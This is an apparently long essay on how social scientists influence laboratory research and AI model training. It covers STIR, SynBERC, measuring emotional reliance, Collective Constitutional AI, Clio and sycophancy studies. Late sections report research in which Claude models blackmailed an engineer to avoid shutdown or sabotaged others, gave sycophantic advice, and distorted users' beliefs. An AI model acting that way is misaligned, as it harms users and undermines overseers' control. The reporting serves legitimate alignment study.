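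The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the questions caused the changes. The visitors chose whether to use the questions, and those who got on well with a laboratory would have found it easier to bring out the sheet every week. The visitors also reported the effects of their own visits, and had reason to hope they would find some.

Most of the changes were modest. Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, asked critical questions about safety during a presentation, and several people started wearing lab coats again. Another laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles from dishwasher detergent stick to plates found none during the wet part of the cycle. After the idea of looking at the dry part came up in a session with Paul Ellwood, a management student, the researcher switched to it and found many.

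One engineer described a discussion of how his laboratory disposed of nanomaterials as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards, he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they counted as hazardous waste. The group couldn't decide. He and Bastien Miorin, the visiting social scientist, concluded that such discussions can at least reveal a problem that needs a policy from higher up.

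These results reach the third of the five steps on the scale of influence, a changed practice, though some didn't last. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left one laboratory, its director said changes had survived only where they were related to a student's own research motivations. Evidence for the fifth step, a change in what the laboratory chose to work on, is much weaker. Fisher and Guston report that Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, showed one group that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions. The group's director said only that the time to reconsider the research agenda might be approaching.

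Researchers are still using the method. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, describe twelve weeks of sessions with early-career scientists on a German pandemic project. Five scientists started and one dropped out for lack of time. Most of the changes were in awareness and attitude. For example, one scientist first named only project partners and companies as stakeholders, and later added people in public spaces. But the interviewer asked the same questions before and after, and by the end the scientist may simply have had a better idea of what interested the interviewer.

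### What the four questions leave alone

Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist and one of Fisher's ten students, took out the sheet more than a hundred times in a Basel laboratory that engineered cells and enzymes to make valuable chemicals. He became the method's most searching critic in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*.

A researcher there, whom Stavrianakis calls Giovanni, was working on a cheaper way to produce an antibiotic. It was meant to treat infections that resist existing drugs, but few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics. Under "alternatives", Giovanni proposed also looking for partners in the cosmetics industry, since the drug worked against acne too. Stavrianakis noticed that nobody felt any tension in justifying a project meant to save lives by its use in skin care as well. He typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping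 to provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni told him that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

Giovanni already understood his situation. The questions helped him describe it and deal with it, but gave neither man a reason to ask whether the research still served its original purpose. Stavrianakis argues that STIR was bound to work like this because it started from what the scientists already considered relevant, so the anthropologist reflected their own views back to them. Fisher wanted to "give the lie" to the idea that social scientists slow research down, and a visitor who has to disprove that idea will find it awkward to suggest that some research should slow down.

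At a workshop in 2010, Schuurbiers presented examples of scientists reflecting on the values behind their research, and Fisher pressed him on why anyone should care unless something changed as a result. Yet practices are easiest to change when the change helps the experiment, and Fisher worried aloud that "we're simply doing the modern project better."

His defence was that scientists are highly autonomous and that outside attempts to control them had been ineffective. That is a fair reason to start with decisions at the bench, but those decisions don't amount to a research policy. A laboratory can choose its catalysts thoughtfully for years while a ministry or company decides how the nanotubes will be used.

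### Embedded ethics in medical AI

Yaddanapudi and colleagues mention that researchers have applied STIR to artificial intelligence, but there seems to be no AI counterpart to the 30 laboratory studies. The closest approach is embedded ethics, which McLennan and colleagues (2022) proposed for medical AI in *Embedded ethics*. In this approach, an ethicist works with the developers throughout a project and regularly exchanges ideas with them, instead of reviewing the system at the end.

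*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024) describes embedding ethicists or social scientists in health projects. They attend the team's regular meetings, share its workplace when they can, and move between the ethical literature and the developers' current problems. The main benefit it reports is that teams become more sensitive to new concerns. In STIR's terms, this is a change in awareness, which is weaker evidence than a changed system. Developers seem to want the help. In focus groups reported in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), they suggested putting bioethicists on research teams.

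The ethicists on 4D PICTURE, a project building tools to help with decisions about cancer care, have also faced Stavrianakis's problem, which they discuss in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025). They think ethicists should be close to the research at present, because general principles don't tell a team how to make trade-offs. But they warn that ethicists this close to the work may never address more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care.

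### The anthropologists at SynBERC

Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett wanted to ask fundamental questions from the start. Rabinow was an anthropology professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and had held a fellowship to study molecular biology. Bennett, then a doctoral student in anthropology, had worked on science and religion and on the ethics of stem cell research. In 2006 they joined the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley by the chemical engineer Jay Keasling. The center aimed to turn biology into an engineering discipline, in which people could design living cells from standard parts.

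The NSF required the centre to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. Rabinow led this research and named it Human Practices. It was one of the centre's four main research programmes, alongside three technical ones, so on paper he had the standing that ELSI researchers lacked.

Rabinow and Bennett wrote in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* that collaboration "requires more than observation and advice". They wanted biologists and anthropologists to work out together what the problems were, while the science was still taking shape. They also wanted everyone to judge the work by whether it helped people flourish, including through things like courage, friendship and justice. Two British social scientists, Balmer and Bulpin, reviewed Rabinow and Bennett's book *Designing Human Practices* (2012) with some sympathy. They thought this approach asked scientists to change how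 they saw themselves and their work, perhaps completely.

Rabinow also made a more concrete demand, that the centre prepare for misuse and accidents. He feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a dangerous virus. He said he had proposed practical measures in memoranda, published papers and private conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored them. Keasling replied that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently and that the terrorist scenario was "kind of far-fetched".

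The arrangement broke down in 2010, as Jennifer Gollan reported in a New York Times article that GMWatch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). In March the NSF reported that parts of the security research appeared "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and said that progress would need a change of leadership. This must have stung, since Rabinow had insisted that observation was not enough. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and the centre's strategic director, replaced him. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, saying that he had begun to worry "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are". Three of his doctoral students, including Stavrianakis, also left the centre.

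Keasling told Gollan that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, said that Rabinow, who was paid about $723,000 over five years, had never written a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. The centre's industrial partners had also asked for advice on how to talk to the public after a disaster, but never received it. Rabinow answered that his work wasn't hard to understand and that a public communication plan wasn't his job.

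The NSF had given at least part of the explanation for Rabinow's removal, though Sharp, writing for an advocacy group critical of the field, called it "mysterious and largely unexplained". Costa's account is the most believable, although he was hardly neutral. He said the biologists had been waiting for Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow had been waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. He named both Keasling and Rabinow among the people who might have championed the security work but didn't.

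Bennett agrees that Human Practices disappointed everyone, including him. He blames the unequal authority of biologists and anthropologists, and what each group's training had left it unable to do. He still calls the experiment "resolutely successful" because it exposed these obstacles, though almost any failure would meet that standard.

Bennett had meanwhile become director of Human Practices at the BIOFAB, a related facility for making standard biological parts. Its two directors never settled what his role was. One said in public that he kept the engineers "from slipping into nerd rapture", while the other said more privately that having him around was useful. Bennett left in 2011 after concluding that he couldn't do serious work on those terms.

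### The roles on offer

Under Endy, the centre's programme became simply "Practices". Palmer and Endy, both from Stanford's bioengineering department, wrote in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC* (2013) that its purpose was to help "evaluate and guide best practices and policies". The centre later listed responsible innovation and protecting health and the environment among its successes. Biologists may well have found this work more useful than Rabinow's, but engineers were now choosing the questions. Xerox's research centre had similarly kept using the word "practice" as it lost patience with the anthropologists who had introduced it.

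Balmer and other British social scientists who joined synthetic biology projects later compared the roles their colleagues had expected them to play. Some were expected to speak for the public or predict the technology's consequences. Others became the resident critic, or a kind of wife who looked after relationships while the scientists did the important work. They preferred to be partners in producing knowledge, or sometimes tricksters who unsettled assumptions. Much of the trouble at SynBERC looks like a disagreement about roles, since the companies wanted help talking to the public and Rabinow had come to be a partner and critic.

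The quarrel also made things harder for others. Balmer and Bulpin report that natural scientists and engineers began using Rabinow's name as shorthand for their anxieties about having social scientists around. One way to avoid such anxieties is to work with people who have less status to protect. *Left to their own devices* describes ten months with six students from Sheffield who had entered a synthetic biology competition in 2010. They spent several hours a week on "sociotechnical circuits", a tool for reflecting on how their project was developing. Students may be more willing than professors to try this, but they can't change a research centre's direction.

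STIR's visitors got changes in about two thirds of their laboratories by asking for very little. Researchers could refuse any suggestion, and the ones they accepted often made their experiments work better. Rabinow had a formal position and a funder's mandate, but he was challenging what the biologists thought their work was for. He also failed to produce practical things that his colleagues wanted, so the challenge alone doesn't explain why he lost his post. If he had delivered the handbook first, he might have lasted longer, but he might also have become the safety consultant he never meant to be. His mandate gave him little protection, because the NSF, which had insisted that the centre include people like him, also called for a new leader when his work didn't look useful enough.

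Post-training at an AI developer involves many small decisions of the kind STIR handled well, such as how much weight to give a reward signal for pleasing users. An engineer who had to list the considerations and alternatives might well choose differently. The same exercise would have little effect on a release date, because the engineer doing it probably didn't choose the date.

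## How does a finding about people become a change in an AI model?

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer interviews users and notices that some of them now talk to the chatbot in the evening instead of ringing their friends. To act on this, the engineers who train the model need example answers to train on, or a score that a program can calculate for thousands of conversations. Most of the choices involved in turning the interviews into a score are social science judgments, whoever makes them.

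Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide this work into four levels. Most of them are at Microsoft Research, and they adapted the scheme from one that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. For emotional reliance on a chatbot, the levels would be:

1. The background concept covers everything people might mean by emotional reliance.
2. The systematized concept is the definition the team settles on, including the observable signs that count.
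3. The measurement instruments are the means of applying the definition, such as a guide for human raters or a program that scores conversations.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

The scheme lets people argue about a definition separately from whether an instrument captures it. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype. Each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted, and they may well have decided differently, so it is hard to know what the resulting scores measure.

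### Defining emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a useful public account of the whole process. It covers emotional reliance along with suicide, self-harm and severe symptoms such as psychosis.

Reliance on a model is a very broad background concept. It covers a widow who chats with a model every night and a teenager who asks one to interpret every message from his girlfriend. Either might be better or worse off for it. OpenAI narrowed the concept by separating healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

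That definition seems sensible, but it depends heavily on the user losing something elsewhere. A man who had no friends before he started using the chatbot has none to neglect, so he may fall outside the definition unless his well-being visibly suffers. Yet a sociologist who studies isolation might worry about him more than any other user, or might decide that he has gained the most. Fieldwork is good evidence on such questions, and it is most useful before anyone has built a test.

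The definition then needs indicators, which are the observable signs that count towards it. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. Their indicators are patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and the measurement is the number of times these patterns occur. For emotional reliance, the indicators might include a user saying she prefers the model to people, or that she cancelled plans to keep talking to it. Simply adding these up would be a mistake, because one cancelled plan may matter more than ten remarks about how nice the chat is. A social scientist should therefore help decide how to combine them.

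Engineers need a definition that a stranger could apply to a transcript, with the borderline cases settled. Many ethnographers would find this crude, but writing the definition in ordinary language lets other people challenge it. Few of them could challenge the code of a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Wallach and colleagues describe how disabled people might notice that a definition of demeaning text had left out calling them "inspirational", which an engineer might never have thought to include.

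The interviews were about people's lives, whereas the indicators concern what users type. Most of OpenAI's published results are even further removed from people's lives, because they concern whether the model gives such users a good answer. A user's reliance could keep growing even if the answers are excellent.

### Two coders and 200 conversations

To test a definition, a team can write a coding guide and ask two people to apply it independently to the same conversations. The guide should include examples that count and similar-looking ones that don't.

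The team has to search for likely conversations, perhaps by looking for certain phrases, because a random sample would contain too few. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, so a random sample of 200 users would include fewer than one on average. The search will miss people who express attachment in other ways. The team can use the resulting sample to test the guide, but not to estimate how common reliance is.

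Suppose the two coders, working through 200 such conversations, produce these labels for emotional reliance:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 170 of the 200 conversations, or 85 percent, but most of the agreement is on conversations that neither found worrying. Two coders who rarely flagged a conversation as worrying would agree much of the time by chance, even without reading the conversations.

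Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder said yes to 45 conversations, which is 22.5 percent, and no to 77.5 percent. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said yes 0.225 × 0.225 = 5.1 percent of the time and no 0.775 × 0.775 = 60.1 percent of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of about 65.1 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders covered:

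kappa = (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) = 0.199 / 0.349 ≈ 0.57

Researchers often call a value like this moderate. At least one coder said yes to 60 conversations, but both said yes to only 30 of them. A model trained on these labels would learn from a category whose boundaries depend on who did the coding.

Kappa depends partly on how common the category is. If each coder had said yes half the time, the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa also can't show why the coders disagreed. Here the disagreements split evenly, 15 on each side, so neither coder is simply stricter than the other. They seem to have different ideas of what reliance is. One may have counted users who wish the chatbot good night, while the other counted users who consult it before every decision.

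The next step is to read the 30 disputed conversations with both coders. This may reveal a gap in the guide that a single sentence would close. It may also show that the definition covers two different things, companionship and dependence on advice, and that each needs its own label and probably its own kind of answer from the model. An engineer in a hurry might drop the disputed conversations as noise, which would raise kappa but discard the evidence of what was wrong with the definition.

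OpenAI had the same difficulty with real experts. Clinicians who judged whether its models' responses were desirable agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would have been roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians had called half of the responses undesirable, and lower if the labels were more lopsided. The clinicians may still have been competent, since there is often more than one defensible way to answer a person in distress.

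Agreement between coders isn't enough, because both can be measuring the wrong thing. Wallach and colleagues list several other checks. Discriminant validity is whether a measure differs from measures of other things, so a reliance score that only picked out long or sad conversations would fail. Predictive validity is whether the measure predicts something outside the conversation, such as whether the users it flags later report spending less time with friends. A team should also consider the consequences of using the measure. For example, a filter for demeaning text might block answers to members of the groups it was meant to protect when they ask for help writing about their own lives.

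### Who gets to judge

The choice of raters changes the labels too. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues compare sociolinguists, who are trained to spot patterns of language, with members of the groups concerned, who know how it feels to be demeaned. Crowdworkers are probably the cheapest but may need more training. For emotional reliance, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries. Its members mostly meet people who have sought help, so an anthropologist who had watched ordinary users at home might apply the label differently.

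*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of AI-generated images that four Google researchers ran with 37 participants in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. They judged the images alone and then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. The researchers left "good" and "representation" undefined because they wanted to learn what the participants meant by them.

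Existing automated tests mostly check whether a picture shows physical things correctly. Participants cared about this, and complained that the model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower. But they also noticed when pictures of an island had no beaches, and wanted regional details like the right kind of sari. They objected to scenes that made no social sense, including people boating at a Sikh temple and women at a press club, where women go to protest, dressed as if for a picnic. They also cared about connotation, and a set of pictures in which every Pakistani man had a beard suggested a Western stereotype, even though many Pakistani men do have beards.

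The researchers call this a thick evaluation. The name comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between a thin description of a wink, as the closing of one eye, and a thick description, which includes what the wink means.

People from the same country disagreed about the same pictures. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended images of women in traditional clothes as true to what you see in the bazaar, though the same participant called a crop top "very me". Another wanted at least one of the four images to show a more modern woman. A Kashmiri participant pointed out that headscarves, which might add diversity to a picture elsewhere, showed only the majority where she lived. She also wanted to see Muslim women without headscarves, and non-Muslim women.

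Suppose a company asks a panel of five people about each image and keeps the majority answer. An image of a woman in traditional dress might pass or fail depending on who is on the panel. If one of the five belongs to a group that sees the images differently, her answer will disappear from the final labels nearly every time, and the dataset will show more agreement than there was. The company could keep each group's answers separate, but engineers would then have to decide which group's score to train on, and they can't settle that with statistics.

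Participants also struggled to put some of their judgments into words. When asked why a picture was wrong, they said things like "there's a vibe". The knowledge behind these judgments came from living in a place and may never fit into a coding guide. A Sri Lankan participant thought discussing the images as a group helped people notice more in the next round, so the workshops were partly training the raters.

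Qadri and colleagues want developers to use both kinds of evaluation. A workshop can show what matters to people, and a cheap automated test can then check the things that can be scored every time the model changes. The study concerned images, but its method would also suit chatbots. For example, the sentence "you're the only one I can tell" may suggest isolation in one household and an ordinary wish to keep something from one's parents in another.

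### What engineers do with the labels

Once a team trusts its labels, it can use them in several ways. For each use, the social scientist has a different choice to make and engineers need something different.

| Use | What a social scientist can decide | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Which situations to test, and what a good answer looks like | Many hard cases and a consistent way to score them |
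| Training examples or reward signal | How to balance warmth against encouraging other relationships | Example answers, or a scorer that is cheap to run and hard to fool |
| Written specification | What principle the model should follow, and why | Wording that also covers conflicts with other rules |
| Monitoring | Which signs are serious enough to act on | A threshold and an acceptable rate of false alarms |

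OpenAI used its work on emotional reliance in most of these ways. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad model behavior, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside experts review its definitions. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the models' responses. OpenAI then post-trained the model further and revised the Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior, to make it more explicit that the model should support users' real-world relationships. It also added reminders to take breaks and made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for future models.

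On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated test rated 97 percent of the new model's answers as acceptable, up from 50 percent for the version released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists emotional reliance, a new category, in the same table as older ones such as non-violent hate, where the score rose only from 0.800 to 0.853. Defining and measuring emotional reliance made it one of the things that engineers routinely check.

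The same taxonomies guided the training and the automated scoring, so a near-perfect score shows that the model learned OpenAI's definition, which could still be a poor one. The clinicians provided a more independent check and found that the model gave 42 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. Their result doesn't contradict the larger improvement, because the baseline is different, but it is probably the better guide to what an expert would notice.

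On the five-step scale of influence, this work reached the third step, a changed model. It might someday reach the fourth, though OpenAI did not say whether a poor score for emotional reliance would stop a release. The outside experts OpenAI credited were clinicians rather than anthropologists or sociologists. Other social scientists could in principle take the same route, but few engineers would dispute a clinician's authority to write an ideal answer to a suicidal user. An ethnographer writing an ideal answer to a lonely user would find it harder to get the same deference.

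Engineers have good reason to want a numerical measure of a problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that already have public tests, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on a model and kept improving its scores. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on tests they had not trained against.

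If this holds more widely, reducing a problem will become easy once someone has measured it well. The scarce skill will be turning a worry about people into a test worth optimising. A bad test would also become more dangerous, since the agents could improve the score just as efficiently.

### What the score leaves out

Findings that can't be expressed as a score are usually lost before they reach the model. An interviewer might learn that a user began confiding in the chatbot after his father's death, when his brother stopped answering the phone, but the label will just be "reliance: yes". Xerox's repair database lost much the same kind of detail.

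Labels can also miss reliance, because it develops over weeks and a label usually covers one answer or one conversation. A user who says good night to the chatbot every evening for a year might never write a message that looks alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, and says it is working on models that recognise them. So far this work covers self-harm and harm to others.

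Conversation data also stop when the user closes the app, a limit that Anthropic's researchers ran into with Clio. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not to replace them. He may then call a friend, open a different chatbot, or learn to stop mentioning the subject. Either of the last two would lower OpenAI's count of attached users. OpenAI estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory answers about emotional reliance by about 80 percent in everyday use, but it published no comparable figure for whether users' friendships improved.

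To find out, someone would have to ask the users, preferably more than once and with their consent. Social scientists know how to run such studies, but the results take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. A team under pressure would understandably rely on the score instead.

Even an excellent measurement may change nothing. Wallach and colleagues warn that understanding a problem better has often failed to improve policies or practices, and that measurement must come with a sustained effort to get research used in decisions.

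### Whether the training takes hold

Even if the company accepts a recommendation in full and trains the model accordingly, the model may not follow it outside the situations it was trained on. Writing in December on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

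One reason, researchers at Anthropic have suggested, is that examples don't fully determine what a model learns from them. For instance, a new model trained on a thousand conversations in which a model encourages a lonely user to see friends might learn to care about the user's other relationships, or it might learn to add a sentence about friends whenever the word "lonely" appears. Both lessons fit the examples, and only a test in a different situation would show which one the model had learned. The researchers proposed first training the model on documents that explain its written specification and the reasons behind it, so that it draws the intended lesson from the examples.

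Some evidence suggests that reasons help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in others it could sabotage a competitor's work or frame someone for a crime. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 call for social scientists, worked on the study.

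The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, and its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

The researchers then tried training the model instead on ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word), the model did as well on the test as with about 85 million tokens of the near-copies. It also did better in a separate, broader audit. Careful writing mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the company's constitution, the rate rose to 19 percent.

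Anthropic's constitution is new to a model, so the team also trained models on documents about it and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In others, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results should encourage social scientists, because explaining why something matters is a large part of what they do. An ethnographer who gives engineers 200 labels might help them more by also describing how a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot, and explaining why a lecture about making friends could feel like a rejection. But blackmail and sabotage are very different from a chatbot's effects on its users, so researchers would need to test the same method before assuming it would teach a model to handle emotional reliance.

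OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, before its final post-training, on documents in which AIs behave well or badly. The choice of documents made no substantial difference in more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. The researchers called these early negative results and still hoped that other versions would work. Anthropic used different documents and models, so the two findings can both be right. Together they suggest that the details matter and that nobody yet understands them well.

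A social scientist whose advice has gone into training should therefore ask for tests that look nothing like the training examples. If those examples show users who say they are lonely, the test might use a programmer who keeps inventing small problems at three in the morning to prolong the conversation. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the training data would write the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to a test is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A researcher may have to refuse when an engineer asks for her best test conversations as training data, and she will need to explain why.

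If training doesn't change the model's behavior, the company can still monitor conversations or change the product around the model, for example by adding reminders to take a break. But monitoring for something rare produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. Among 100,000 users, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. That might be acceptable if the company only suggests that flagged users take a break, but not if it contacts their parents.

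## Which technical changes can be traced to them?

Companies seldom reveal whose finding led to a change in a model. The best evidence is a document in which the researchers describe what they found and what engineers did about it. Anthropic has published a few of these. Elsewhere, a change often comes months or years after a warning, and connecting the two is partly guesswork.

### Clio and the misuse that classifiers missed

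Anthropic's Societal Impacts team built Clio to learn what people used Claude for, but it also proved good at catching people who abused the service. McCain, who built it, is a research engineer.

In the system described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts, and a last check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts can see that many people are asking for help with, say, dream interpretation, without reading the conversations. When the researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they already knew, it put 94 percent in the right category.

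Some misuse is visible only across a group of conversations. For example, many accounts were asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts were part of an automated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. It also removed accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and others that used an identical, elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play.

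The team then used Clio to check the safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation looked, and the researchers compared the average rating for each group with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless conversations, such as requests for help with a CV and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so some of these apparent mistakes may have been Claude's.

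The evidence that Clio changed Anthropic's practice is strong, but it all comes from inside the company. The people who ran the analysis also reported the bans, and McCain told Field that Anthropic went on to make Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". In August 2026 Anthropic, which had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, said its standard practice was to share any misuse the tool reveals with the Safeguards team. This counts as a changed product, the third step on the scale of influence, although the change was to the safeguards around Claude rather than to the model.

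Clio was designed to study users without identifying them, but Anthropic switches off some of its privacy protections for safety work. In those cases, Anthropic keeps small groups in the results, skips the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see these results.

### Rules from a thousand Americans

Saffron Huang first worked with Anthropic as an outsider. In March 2023, she and the co-founder of her nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, approached the company about a joint project. According to her Knight First Amendment Institute biography, she has a Harvard degree in applied mathematics and computer science, with minors in government and German.

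At the time, Claude's constitution was a list of principles written by Anthropic's staff. During post-training, a model compared possible answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and these choices provided a reward signal. Huang and her collaborators wanted to know what would happen if members of the public wrote the principles instead.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, who had caused problems in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers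 removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

Simply choosing the most popular statements would have let a large group outvote a small one. Instead, the researchers used software to sort participants by how they voted, which produced two groups, and multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

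If 90 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81. If 99 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agree, it scores 0.69. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have entered the constitution. It was set there only because the researchers worked down the public's list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution contained. They matched the number partly to reduce the risk of the training going wrong.

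About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. It also included principles favoring answers that were easy to understand and took account of people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described what the AI should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what the AI should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The models also differed in some conversations. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's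 model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

The experiment is unusually good evidence that public input can change a model, because it changed nothing else. It doesn't show that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution and gave neither model a rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

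The public's influence was also limited from the beginning. Someone proposed that the AI should report illegal activity, but the researchers removed the statement because a new constitution couldn't give the model a way to do so. That was technically sensible, but it meant that participants had a say in how the assistant should speak and not in what it should be able to do.

Neither experimental model was the Claude that customers used. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added to the constitution one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights. That reaches the third step, and the company's own statement makes the link about as clear as it could be, but this is only one principle from a document with 95 ideas. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company published a new constitution in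 January 2026 that moved from rigid rules to principle-based reasoning. The effect of any one borrowed principle is harder to trace in that kind of constitution.

### Relationship advice as training data

In late 2025 most of the Societal Impacts team told Field they wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its models and products. The clearest example of such use came a few months later in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Huang, Handa, Durmus, Ganguli and others.

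They found about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to someone they fancied. An automatic grader classified Claude as sycophantic in 9 percent of them. The rate was 38 percent for spirituality and 25 percent for relationships. The team concentrated on relationships because people asked about them much more often, which made them the largest source of sycophantic conversations.

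The team then looked for a cause and found that users challenged Claude's advice in 21 percent of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Across all the conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of those where a user pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the rest. Claude also had only the user's side of the story, which made it harder to stay neutral when a user insisted that her boyfriend was manipulating her.

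The researchers collected the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail, and used them to write fictional scenarios for training. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. To test the new models, the team gave them the first part of real conversations in which an older Claude had flattered the user. The new models had to continue as though they had written those replies themselves, which made it harder to stop flattering the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

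The finding reached training, which puts it on the third step, but it is less clear how much of the improvement the finding caused. Anthropic changes many things between models and, as it acknowledges, it trained no comparison model without the new scenarios. Claude was also the grader in both training and testing, so the new model may partly have learned to match Claude's idea of frank advice.

A related study from January seems to have had less effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. In some of the worst conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to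 send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

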